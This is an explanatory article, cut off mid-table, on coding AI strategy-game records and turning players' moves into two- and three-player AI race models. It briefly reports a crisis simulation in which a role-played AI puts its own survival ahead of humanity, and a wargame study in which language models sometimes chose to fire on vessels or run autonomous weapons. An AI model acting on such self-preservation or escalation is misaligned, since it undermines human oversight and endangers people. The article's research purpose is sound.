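# Turning moves from AI strategy games into parts of race models

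## AI strategy games and two-player race models

An AI strategy game is an exercise in which people play governments, AI companies or other parties, and a facilitator decides what their moves bring about. Armies have trained officers with such exercises, which they call wargames, since the late eighteenth century. Policy researchers often call them tabletop exercises. A race model is much simpler. It is a mathematical game in which developers competing for a prize trade speed against safety. Researchers use both to study the worry that states and companies competing to build very capable AI will skimp on safety because a rival might otherwise build it first.

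Strategy games and race models have opposite weaknesses. People in a strategy game can do almost anything they think of, from breaking up a company to blockading Taiwan, and afterwards it is hard to tell which actions mattered. In a race model every result follows from stated assumptions, but the developers can do only what the modeller wrote down, which is usually to go faster or slower. An analyst can combine the two methods by taking a move that players repeatedly make and adding it to the model as a new player, action, payoff term, or rule about who knows what and who moves when. Nobody appears to have published a study that goes from the record of an AI strategy game to a changed race model, though each half of that process has its own literature.

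### How a strategy game is played

Intelligence Rising is among the best documented of the AI strategy games. It goes back to 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that "did not end well", according to CSER's short history of the game, *Intelligence Rising*. For the next two years Avin's own version had hardly any rules. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox's *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes how players chose their own roles and actions, and the facilitator decided the results based on their own understanding of how the world works. Players launched research projects, taxed technology companies, lobbied governments, lured researchers from one country to another and spied. To keep moves realistic but not timid, the organisers suggested that about one action in ten should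 be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening. The sessions produced plenty of variety but were hard to compare with one another, so the designers fixed the set of roles and wrote rules for research.

The structured game has four teams. Two play states, usually the US and Chinese governments, and two play multinational technology companies, usually an American one such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. The designers had tried other casts in earlier, free-form versions of the game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, report that teams with neither AI research capacity nor the authority to govern it had few moves available and seldom changed the outcome. Between four and twelve people play for about four hours. Each turn represents two years, and a session often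 covers ten to fourteen years.

Each turn starts with negotiation. Every team then submits two policy actions and a research allocation without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn, and the facilitator resolves all the submissions together. The policy actions are free-form and can include a treaty, a tax, a hiring drive or a cyberattack. Because each team gets only two, its attention is scarce. A US team that uses one on the next election has one left for everything else.

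Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. In an early tabletop version, each organisation divided a limited number of "talent" units between research and products. It rolled one die for each unit it put into a project, so more talent made a breakthrough more likely but not certain. When the pandemic stopped people meeting, the team built an online version and reduced the tree to two lanes, one for language and world-modelling and the other for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The top level is what the designers call radically transformative AI, AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

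The facilitator also tracks each team's budget and its ratings for soft power, hard power and cyber power. A team's actions raise or lower these scores, and the facilitator considers them when deciding whether an action works. All teams share a global stability rating, which starts at 7 out of 10. Any team may keep a policy action or its research secret, and the facilitator then works out the result in private. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a die roll determines whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy on the final turn, each of them rolls, and a single unsafe result means a bad ending for everyone.

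Much depends on the facilitator's judgement. A ruling on the nationalization of a company or the safety of an advanced system can decide a game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their three facilitators differed somewhat in how they made such rulings. Their findings are based on what those facilitators noted and remembered of 43 games.

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, runs its games quite differently. Its Day After AGI exercises are named for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten to sixteen people play members of a single US National Security Council committee and spend two hours advising the president on a crisis that unfolds over two scripted turns. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and notetakers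 record the discussion. Nobody plays the rival. In the scenario that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on in *Infinite Potential*, for example, the news that China has started a 200-billion-dollar AGI programme comes from the script. The exercise therefore provides evidence about how Americans weigh their options, but not about how China would respond.

In a crisis simulation run by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the *AI 2027* forecast, about a dozen people each play one role, and one of them plays the AI. Steven Adler played the AI and described the experience in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, with AI abilities growing at the forecast's pace. Adler rolled dice to determine the AI's values, and the result was an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

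### The parts of a formal game

A game in the mathematical sense has five parts. The players are the decision-makers. The actions are the choices open to each player, who cannot take an action the modeller has left out. The payoffs are numbers for what each player gains or loses under every combination of choices. Where chance affects the outcome, players compare averages weighted by probability. The information structure is who knows what, and when. The order of play is who moves before whom, or whether everyone moves at once.

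Intelligence Rising has a looser version of each of these parts. The four teams are its players. A research allocation is close to a formal action because it divides a fixed stock, but teams do not choose their two policy actions from a set list. Victory conditions stand in for payoffs, though participants may care just as much about playing a president convincingly or averting a catastrophe that some of them study professionally. The option of secrecy is an information structure. Teams must commit before seeing one another's choices, which game theorists call simultaneous play.

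Strategy games and race models reach results differently. In a strategy game, people play and the facilitator rules on what happens. A modeller who has fixed the five parts instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player could gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. To test a candidate, the modeller checks this condition for each player in turn. Everyone may still dislike an equilibrium, because the test doesn't consider what players could gain by changing their choices together.

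### The first AI race model

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is the standard starting point for models of AI races. The three researchers, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, released it as a technical report in 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

In their model, any number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions s from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad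 for a team as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. Suppose they have all settled on the same s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and one of them considers trimming its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, because with probability s the AI succeeds and the team then gets 1 where it would have got 1 − e. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/μ. Against that, in the 1/n of cases where the team was going to win anyway, it now runs ε more risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when gain and cost are equal, which gives

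s = μ/(en),

or full safety, s = 1, whenever μ is at least as large as en.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose s = 1/5, and the chance is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that it helps to build trust between teams and to encourage them to merge. They also find that knowledge can make the race more dangerous, a result they call surprising. For two teams with the original values of μ and e, their formulas give a two-in-three chance of disaster when each team knows its own capability, and the same chance when every team knows everyone's.

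This model allows more than two racers, but much of the later work has only two, including Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), in which two firms adjust their speed from moment to moment. Two-player games are easier to work with. When each player has two actions, two players produce four outcomes, which fit in a small table that anybody can check by hand, while four players produce sixteen. But limiting the race to two players also removes most of the politics. They can agree or fail to agree, but they cannot form a coalition against a third player, and nobody outside the race can regulate it, pay for restraint, or take over one of the racers.

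### The baseline model

The baseline model below is a minimal race in which two developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 100. Each chooses one of two actions, Safe or Fast. The model's numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and are useful mainly because they make the arithmetic easy.

Developers win in proportion to a weight. A Safe project has a weight of 1 and a Fast project a weight of 4, so a Fast developer facing a Safe one wins four times in five. Each Fast project also adds 20 percentage points to the risk of a disaster, and a disaster pays everyone 0. Both developers choose once and at the same moment. Each knows all of these numbers and does not know what the other is choosing. A developer's expected payoff is then

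100 × (own weight ÷ sum of both weights) × (1 − 0.2 × number of Fast projects).

If both go Safe, there is no risk and each wins half the time, so each can expect 100 × 1/2 × 1 = 50. If A goes Fast while B stays Safe, the risk is 20%, so A can expect 100 × 4/5 × 0.8 = 64 and B can expect 100 × 1/5 × 0.8 = 16. If both go Fast, neither gains an edge and the risk is 40%, so each can expect 100 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 30.

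| | B goes Safe | B goes Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes Safe** | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A goes Fast** | A 64, B 16 | A 30, B 30 |

If B goes Safe, A gets 64 from Fast and 50 from Safe. If B goes Fast, A gets 30 from Fast and 16 from Safe. Fast is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so the only equilibrium is for both to go Fast. Each then gets 30 instead of the 50 they would each get if both went Safe, and together they run a 40% risk of a disaster neither wanted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to go Safe does not help by itself, because a developer who believes its rival's promise still gains 14 points by going Fast, while the rival loses 34.

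The result does not depend on the particular values 4 and 20. Let w be the weight of a Fast project and r the risk that each one adds. Racing is the better choice, whatever the other side does, as long as r is less than (w − 1)/(2w). With w = 4, that threshold is 37.5 percentage points. Above it, Safe is the better choice whatever the other side does, and the race stops without negotiation. With r at 20 points, racing is the better choice whenever w is more than about 1.67. The dilemma therefore arises when speed brings a real advantage and disaster is a moderate risk.

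The payoff for losing contains an assumption that deserves more suspicion. A developer that loses to a careful rival gets 0, the same as in a disaster, which in the terms of Armstrong and colleagues is an enmity of 1. If each developer instead valued the other's safe success at more than about 41 out of 100, both would go Safe. Nobody knows whether real companies and governments are above or below that threshold, and there is no reason to think they are all on the same side.

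The baseline model also differs from *Racing to the Precipice* in that every Fast project adds to the risk of disaster, including the loser's. In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster. The baseline model is closer in this respect to the last turn of Intelligence Rising, when each team that deploys has to roll for safety.

### Options that nobody listed

A developer in the baseline model can choose Safe or Fast. In Intelligence Rising, a team that dislikes its prospects can ask its government for help, offer a rival something to slow down, publish its results, or sign a treaty and continue development in secret. A modeller might object that a careful person would have thought of all these moves without running a game.

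The economist Thomas Schelling answered the objection in a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", which Conversable Economist (2020) quotes. Schelling grants most of it. Games motivate people, make them think faster, and let officials try out policies they might not yet want to propose in earnest, but in principle ordinary analysis could reach the same insights. The exception, which Schelling calls an impossibility theorem, is that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can write out in advance "the things that would never occur to him".

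This is close to a tautology, but it matters to modellers. An analyst who doubts a payoff can vary it and see how the result changes, as with the 20 points of risk above. If an action is missing, however, the table still looks complete and the equilibrium is still correct for the game as written, so recalculating won't reveal the omission. In a strategy game, several people with opposed aims come up with the list of actions, each looking for something the others have not prepared for.

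Avin and colleagues similarly argue, following the policy scholar Edward Parson, that role-play suits problems in which the outcome depends on several parties' decisions and the options are ambiguous or poorly known. They add that conflict between players draws out the unusual ideas. They also cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting how people would act in a conflict. Both experts and novices did badly when the experimenters told them to imagine themselves in the other person's position. Groups who played the roles and interacted with one another came much closer to the actual decisions. These results suggest that the interaction is what makes role-play useful, though none of the experiments concerned a race to build AI.

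Conversable Economist instead reads Schelling's remark as a defence of structured economic analysis. It argues that even a basic model of supply and demand makes its user go through the possible reasons for a change in price, and so notice ones they would otherwise have missed. This is partly right, but the possibilities come from categories already in the model. Someone working through the table above will certainly ask what happens if the other side goes Fast, but nothing in the table prompts them to ask what happens if a third party pays the other side not to.

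A game session may also bring up nothing new, as Avin and colleagues admit, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that people on the government teams often struggled to invent effective regulation. An unexpected move shows that somebody in that position could think of it, which is enough to put it on the modeller's list but doesn't show how often a real government would choose it. Game designers can also find their own list of moves too short. The designers of Intelligence Rising had treated computing power as part of a general stock of research capacity, together with researchers and data, until a participant asked for something more specific and they built a separate mechanism for it.

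## How game records are coded

A move belongs on the modeller's list as soon as one player has thought of it. But to find out whether players keep making it, somebody has to go through the records of many games and label what happened in each, which social scientists call coding. A record may be a transcript, a set of written orders, a chat log, or a form the facilitator filled in afterwards. Coding turns it into a table with one row per move, so an analyst can count the rows and other people can check them.

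### From a turn to a table

The analyst first decides what counts as one move. For a game like Intelligence Rising, a sensible unit is a single action by one team in one turn, since teams submit their choices in that form. If each sentence in the transcript counted as a move, a treaty that took an hour to negotiate would be counted dozens of times. Coding a team's whole turn as one move would give a payment and a cyberattack the same label.

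Each row then records who acted, on whom, whether openly or in secret, with what stated aim, and with what result. These columns correspond loosely to the parts of a formal game. The first two suggest players, secrecy belongs to the information structure, and the aim is a clue to payoffs. Coders record an aim only if the team wrote it down or said it aloud. Otherwise they leave the cell empty, because guessing at motives would mean inventing the payoffs that the record is supposed to inform. The result needs its own column because players choose only the action, and the facilitator's ruling or a die roll usually determines what happens.

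The labels come from a codebook, which contains a definition of each label, rules for when it does and does not apply, and a typical example. The exclusions are important. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a chatbot or another person, and coded the messages from the versions of the game that allowed chat. Their label for a strategy of always cooperating requires an unconditional rule, so a proposal that both sides cooperate this round does not qualify. If a speaker promises to cooperate on certain conditions but does not specify what would follow a betrayal, the statement gets its own label, so coders do not have to assign it a strategy the speaker never described.

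The following turn is invented. It has the four usual teams, but each gets only one policy action and the governments have no research to allocate, which leaves six moves. The US government offers the American company quick permits for power plants if it holds back its next model for a turn to allow time for safety tests, and the company accepts. The company publishes its test methods so that others can use them. In private, it tells the facilitator that it is putting all its research into the model it promised to hold back, because it fears falling behind. The Chinese government takes charge of the Chinese company's research to pool their computing power, and the company complies. The Chinese company openly works on chip design and secretly tries to copy the American company's model, but the attempt fails on the die roll.

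| Team | Acts on | Open or secret | Stated aim | Result | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | American company | Open | Time for safety tests | Company accepts | Side payment |
| American company | All teams | Open | Let others use its tests | Methods are public | Public disclosure |
| American company | US government | Secret | Avoid falling behind | Model advances | Defection |
| Chinese government | Chinese company | Open | Pool computing power | Company complies | Disputed |
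| Chinese company | No one | Open | None stated | Chip design improves | Other |
| Chinese company | American company | Secret | None stated | Attempt fails | Theft |

Coding even this short turn requires several rules. The American company's acceptance appears as the result of the government's offer, not as a seventh move. The failed theft still counts as a theft, because the team chose it and it failed only because of a dice roll. One coder might call the fourth row a coalition, since two teams now run one project, while another might call it a nationalization. The codebook could reserve "nationalization" for cases where the government gains the final say over a company's projects, whether or not the company agrees, which would make this row a nationalization. A different rule would be just as defensible, but the analyst has to write one down and apply it to every game.

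Two people then code the same records separately. Ideally neither knows how the game ended, because a coder who knows that it ended in war may read hostility into an early trade deal. Anwar and Georgalos went further and hid the experimental condition, the speakers' identities, and everything the speakers did later. Afterward, the two coders compare their tables and settle each disagreement by going back to the record and the codebook. If the codebook doesn't resolve it, they amend the codebook and recode the affected rows. They also keep their original labels, since these are the only evidence of how clear the codebook was.

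The last step is to count games, not mentions. Suppose that, of ten coded games, one contains nine defections and two others contain one each. Eleven defections look like a pattern, but they come from only three groups of players, and nine of them come from people reacting to one another in the same room. It is more accurate to report defections in three games out of ten. The right denominator, though, is the number of games that produced an agreement, since players can't break an agreement that doesn't exist. If only four of the ten games produced one, players broke agreements in three of those four games.

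### Agreement beyond chance

The analyst measures how far the coders agreed before they settle their differences. The percentage of moves they coded the same way can overstate how reliable the coding is. If hardly any moves are coalitions, two coders who label nearly every move "not a coalition" will agree almost perfectly, even if they haven't read the moves. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance.

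Suppose two coders decide, for each of 100 moves, whether it is a coalition.

| | Second coder: coalition | Second coder: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First coder: coalition** | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| **First coder: not** | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 65 = 85 moves, or 0.85. To find the chance level, imagine that each coder hands out labels at random but keeps to their own overall rate. Both would then say "coalition" for 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of the moves, and both would say "not" for 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.60, so

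kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance. These coders' kappa was 0.625. At least one coder saw a coalition in 35 moves, but both did in only 20, so the number of coalitions is quite uncertain until they discuss their disagreements. The first coder also applied the label to more moves than the second, which often means that the definition is too loose.

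Kappa can be low for rare labels even when coders agree on most moves. If the coders still disagree on fifteen moves, but agree that only 2 are coalitions and that 83 are not, they still agree 85% of the time, but chance agreement rises to about 0.83 and kappa falls to about 0.13. In an extreme case, Anwar and Georgalos's two coders agreed on 98.5% of 198 pieces of chat for a label called "belief prediction", with a kappa of −0.007. Those figures are consistent with one coder using the label once and the other using it twice, never on the same text. Anwar and Georgalos sensibly decline to interpret that label. Strategy games are prone to the same problem, because a move that would change a model a great deal, such as seizing a company, might occur once in a session or not at all.

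### What the Intelligence Rising findings rest on

The largest published source on AI strategy games did not use this procedure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and totaling almost 200 hours. Their account comes from the structured recollection of three facilitators, Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran 20, 19 and 15 of the games, some of them jointly.

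After each game, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form with the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages, and a ranking of how strongly eleven themes had featured, including agreements, military threats, espionage and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed it for 17 of the 43 games. About a quarter of the games also had a report to the client. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a refresher document containing the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then wrote separate answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies or behaviours. Saeri then led a joint session on an online whiteboard, where the three facilitators put their answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into groups and agreed on names. They sorted the answers about recurring play into twelve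 groups.

The facilitators wrote their answers separately, which gave some protection against one person's memory influencing the others'. But this differs from two people coding one record, because the facilitators were recalling largely different games and did the sorting together, so nobody could calculate a kappa. They had also shared lessons for years to improve the game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that the facilitators' reflections are not independent for that reason.

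The twelve groups are also defined more loosely than codes would be. The group on espionage and cyberwarfare includes a company that signs a treaty against advancing AI and secretly continues, while the group on the difficulty of cooperation covers defections from treaties. Anyone counting broken agreements would need to draw on both. Another group covers the disruption caused by US elections, which the rules schedule every second turn and no team chooses. "Nationalization" includes public-private partnerships in one passage but excludes them in the list of recurring trends. These problems matter little in a reflective article, but anyone writing a codebook would have to resolve them before counting.

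Event frequencies are mostly given in phrases such as "in most games", "in quite a few games" and "a large minority of games", and no table shows which events occurred in which session. Readers therefore can't check whether, say, the games with early agreements also ended safely, or whether a pattern appears under all three facilitators or only one.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report further weaknesses. The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the article about it, and they acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The players were unrepresentative too. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk, and most of the rest were for groups that heard of the game by word of mouth.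 Of the 35 games that were not fully remote, 21 were in the UK and 7 in the US. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, which probably made the moves better informed. However, the players were mostly American and European and were more comfortable portraying Western governments and companies than Chinese ones, so a move coded as the Chinese government's would often reflect a Westerner's idea of that government.

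Three experienced people remember a move of this kind and can give examples, so their recollection is good evidence that it comes up, but poor evidence of how often. The 17 forms would be the natural starting point for a proper count because they have the same eleven themes for every game. But they cover only 40% of the games, and facilitators may have been more willing to write up the dramatic ones.

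### Games with a fixed list of actions

Game records are much easier to code if players choose their actions from a list. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) organised 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had them advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The game had two stages and 21 possible actions, from holding fire to calling up reservists, so each team's play became a row of 21 ones and zeros without a coder having to interpret it. In the second stage, each team faced a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo, chosen at random regardless of what the team had done in the first stage. This kept the rows comparable but meant that the players' choices had no consequences.

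Lamparth and colleagues then gave the same briefings to three language models and compared the rows. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the human teams in how often it chose 16 of the 21 actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are of historical interest, but they still show a problem with counting matching actions, which gives every action the same weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet it was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels and to let an AI weapon operate fully automatically. The rows also leave out how a team reached its decision. When the researchers had the models write out the discussion among the players, they found that it kept up a "farcical harmony".

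The SIGNAL wargame uses cards to limit military actions to a known set, but leaves bargaining fairly free. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, designed it at Sandia National Laboratories and the University of California, Berkeley, to study how conflicts escalate between countries with nuclear weapons. Three players run the fictional countries of Orange, Purple and Green. In the first part of each round, they talk, trade and lay out the cards they might use, which lets them threaten and bluff. In the second part, they take turns carrying out what they have laid out. Players wrote down their own moves on worksheets, and the researchers turned the worksheets from 44 board games into data. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that free-form seminar games are harder to turn into data because the actions come as speech or text,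 which takes effort to code and is open to the coder's biases.

The researchers assigned each round one of fourteen "conflict classes", ranked from peace to an exchange of mixed nuclear strikes, based on the most severe action in that round. One example starts in peace, moves to a conventional threat, then to an exchange of conventional attacks, then to a single attack, and ends in a nuclear exchange. Coding each game as a short sequence like this let them compare all 44. Games with early conflict tended to stay in conflict, so the researchers concluded that simulated players may need a memory of earlier rounds. This small step from a coded record to a change in a model has yet to be taken with AI strategy games.

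The ranking loses information, as Lakkaraju and colleagues point out. If anyone uses a nuclear weapon, the round's class no longer shows whether anyone also used conventional forces. The bottom of the scale would be a bigger problem for the study of AI races. A round counts as peace as long as nobody prepares a military action, even if two players form an alliance or one pays another in trade. A scheme built to trace the path to nuclear war would therefore leave out the coalitions and side payments that an analyst of AI races wants to find. Lakkaraju and colleagues recommend choosing the classes to suit the question, and the same worksheets could support a different set.

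A fixed list makes moves easy to compare, but it also brings back the limitation that led people to strategy games. The experts in *Human vs. Machine*, for example, could not choose anything outside a list of 21 options. One way around this is to run open games first, code them, and use the most common moves as the list for a larger and more controlled series.

### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow, and a four-hour game with several simultaneous negotiations can produce a very long record. Researchers have long coded a sample by hand and used software to code the rest. In studies of how people communicate while solving problems together, human raters often code 10% to 25% of the messages to train the software, according to *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025). Language models reduce the need for training data because they can read the codebook.

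Coding instructions written for people can be rewritten for a model or given to it nearly unchanged. In *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025), the researchers wrote a codebook for people, had human coders agree on a reference set of answers, and then rewrote the codebook as a prompt suited to the model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), the researchers kept earlier studies' instructions almost word for word, changing little beyond the answer format, so people and models had substantively the same instructions. Rewriting may improve the model's answers, but keeping the original text makes disagreements easier to interpret because they can't come from different rules.

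Anwar and Georgalos provide the most thorough test of these studies, and the one closest to strategy games, since their players bargain, promise and threaten. They picked 200 chat episodes, 50 of them because they were difficult or rich in strategy, and both researchers coded every speaker. They then split the episodes in half at random, using the first half to develop an automatic classifier and the second half only once, to test it. Testing on separate episodes matters because a classifier will look better on the texts it was tuned on than on new ones.

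The classifier is a program that searches for about 1,150 wordings, which anyone can inspect. A language model drafted the wordings from the codebook but does not do the classifying. On the held-out half, the program chose the same strategy label as the settled human coding 87.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.762. The two human coders had agreed with each other 77.3% of the time before settling their differences, with a kappa of 0.601. The program did at least as well as the humans on ten of the thirteen items it coded.

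This does not quite show that the program codes better than a person. The program was compared with the settled answers, after discussion had removed many of the slips, while each human was compared with another human's first attempt. Anwar and Georgalos also mention that the coders looked at the passages the program had picked out when they settled borderline cases, which may have drawn the answers towards the program's. The program's errors also tend to go in one direction. Of the eighteen held-out statements of a "grim" strategy, in which a single betrayal brings permanent punishment, it put six under the vaguer conditional label, so Anwar and Georgalos treat their count of such threats as a minimum.

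The researchers also compared human coding with a program's and found that their conclusions mostly held under both. Human coders found an identifiable rule in 33.4% of statements and the program in 34.7%, and under both codings people kept promises far more reliably than they carried out threats. The rate for threats was less stable. Speakers who had threatened to punish a betrayal and then suffered one carried out the threat in 61% of 23 cases under the human coding and in 47% of 19 cases under the program's. A modeller's estimate of how credible threats are would therefore depend on which coding they used.

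In a separate exercise, Anwar and Georgalos gave the codebook word for word to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 and had it code 286 statements, without writing a special program for the task. The model agreed with the settled answers about as often (85.3%, kappa 0.638) as the two human coders had agreed with each other (83.2%, kappa 0.620).

Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models that have learned from much the same text may misread a sentence in the same way, and kappa counts a shared mistake as agreement. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and explain each move, which produced 31,949 short explanations. Two language models, both from families that had also supplied players, coded 3,194 of these for whether the player mentioned how long the game might last and whether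 it had a theory about its opponent. Their kappa was 0.79, higher than any in the previous two paragraphs, but it measures only how well the two models agreed with each other.

A similar worry applies to the benchmark in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), which tests whether cheap models can do interpretive coding. A jury of three models produced its reference answers, which the author then audited. The author wanted stable answers with high consensus, so the benchmark may include fewer of the borderline cases that divide human coders. The author suggests adding human answers to later versions where appropriate.

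It is unclear how well any of this would carry over to AI strategy games. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, messages had a median length of two words, and each speaker had two actions to talk about. In Intelligence Rising, four teams can make deals about anything they like. To label a defection, a coder must also know what the team promised, perhaps three turns earlier in a private channel, whereas the classifier reads one episode at a time. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* warns that accuracy alone is not enough, and that coding should also be equally reliable across demographic groups. An equivalent check for strategy games could measure accuracy separately for each team. If a model labeled a partnership a coalition when the American team formed it but a state takeover when the Chinese team did, the coding itself would create a difference between the two countries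 in the data.

### From text to a game tree

Coding produces labelled moves, which a modeller still has to arrange into a game. A language model can also do some of that work. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) presents GameInterpreter, a system that converts a description of a game in ordinary English into a game tree. Each branching point in the tree is a decision by one player or a chance event, each branch is an action, and each end point lists the payoffs. Standard software can then search the tree for equilibria.

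The difficult part is coding what players do not know. In the baseline model, A and B choose at the same moment, but a tree has to put one of them first. A's choice comes at the root, and B then has two decision points, one for each choice A might have made. The modeller joins these points into what game theorists call an information set, to show that B cannot tell them apart. If the program omits this step, it produces a game in which B sees A's choice before moving. The mistake is harmless in the baseline model because Fast is better for B whatever A chooses, but in rock, paper, scissors it would let the second player win every time.

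GameInterpreter works in two stages. A language model first identifies the information sets, then writes the whole game tree as computer code. If the code doesn't run, the system returns the error message and the model tries again. Deng and colleagues tested it on 18 games, with five attempts at each, and checked every tree by hand. With GPT-4o, the system got all 18 games right at least once. Without the first stage, it got only two of the 11 games with hidden information right.

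One correct attempt in five is little use to someone who doesn't already know the answer, so a stricter test requires all five to be correct. GPT-4o passed this test on 11 games: all seven in which players see everything that has happened, but only four of the eleven with hidden information. Size was not the main obstacle, since GPT-4o translated a three-player game with 22 decision points correctly every time but a "nuclear crisis" game with only five correctly just twice. The system did better on 112 descriptions from another research group, nearly all of them two-player games with two actions each. It translated 102 at the first attempt and the other ten at the second.

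GPT-4o is now an old model, and its successors may well make fewer mistakes. But checking that the code runs would not catch the remaining mistakes, because a tree with a missing information set is still a valid tree for a different game. AI strategy games are also full of hidden information, since any team in Intelligence Rising can keep its research or a policy action secret.

A more basic obstacle is that GameInterpreter starts from a description of the rules, which covers what each player could do and how the outcomes compare. A game record contains only the path the players took through the game tree, without the branches they passed over. Deng and colleagues mention earlier work by Daskalakis and others that starts from a story and uses a language model to add decision points where the characters might have acted differently. This is closer to what an analyst of strategy games needs,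 though the added branches come from the language model rather than the players. Coded records from other sessions could supply some of the missing branches, because groups that start from the same position may choose differently. The modeller would still have to provide the payoffs at the ends of those branches.

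## Coalitions between companies and states

Anyone coding records of Intelligence Rising would need a label for teams that join forces. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which teams from the same state form a bloc. The two Chinese teams usually act as one. Their players spend most turns at the same table planning their actions together, although nobody tells them to and the organisers present them as separate teams.

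The American teams are less united. The government players spend the early turns trying to persuade the technology companies to join them or agree on a strategy. The companies typically side with the government but often want something in return, such as lighter regulation, and they act without their government's knowledge much more often than the Chinese companies do. By the middle of a game, teams tend to create joint organisations, such as an American industry collaboration on AI safety or a public-private partnership to build more capable systems.

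Some of this may be a game artefact, a pattern that comes from the game's setup rather than the situation it represents. When a game has two governments and one company from each country, players can see the obvious partners before anyone speaks. The close Chinese bloc may also partly reflect how the mostly Western players think Chinese companies deal with Beijing.

### State backing

A state and a company that act together are easy to put into a race model, but they don't make the race safer. Suppose, in the baseline model, A's government gives A enough chips and electricity to double its weights, to 2 for Safe and 8 for Fast. Both developers still do better by going Fast. A can now expect 100 × 8/12 × 0.6 = 40 and B can expect 20, compared with 30 each before. The risk of disaster stays at 40% because there are still two Fast projects. If B's government does the same for B, both developers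 are back at 30.

A coalition changes the risk only if it changes how many projects race, which takes a deal between developers. The deal can be a merger, in which the members run one project, or a restraint pact, in which they keep separate projects and promise to go slowly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues group both under one label when they report that defections are common in the few games with an agreement to "slow/jointly develop" radically transformative AI.

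Coders can distinguish mergers from restraint pacts by checking whether each member can still choose its own speed after the deal. If it can't, the coder records a merger and the modeller removes a player. Otherwise, the coder records a restraint pact and the modeller keeps all the players. Some coalitions are neither. In Intelligence Rising, companies and states sometimes use a policy action to pool their cyber power against an expected attack, which does not change anyone's research speed.

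### A third developer

A merger and a pact have different effects once the baseline model includes a third developer, C, with the same choices as A and B. Fast is still the better choice for each developer whatever the other two do. If all three race, the risk of disaster is 60%, and each can expect 100 × 1/3 × 0.4 = 13.3.

If A and B merge, their weights add up to 2 for Safe and 8 for Fast, but they count as one project for risk. Both remaining projects still do better by racing. The risk falls to 40%, so the merged pair gets 100 × 8/12 × 0.6 = 40 and C gets 20. If A and B split their 40 equally, each gets 20.

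Suppose instead that A and B sign a restraint pact and C keeps racing. Only one project is now Fast, so the risk is 20%. C gets 100 × 4/6 × 0.8 = 53.3. A and B each get 100 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 13.3, the same as they get in the full race.

| Arrangement | A and B, each | C | Risk of disaster | What a member gets by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
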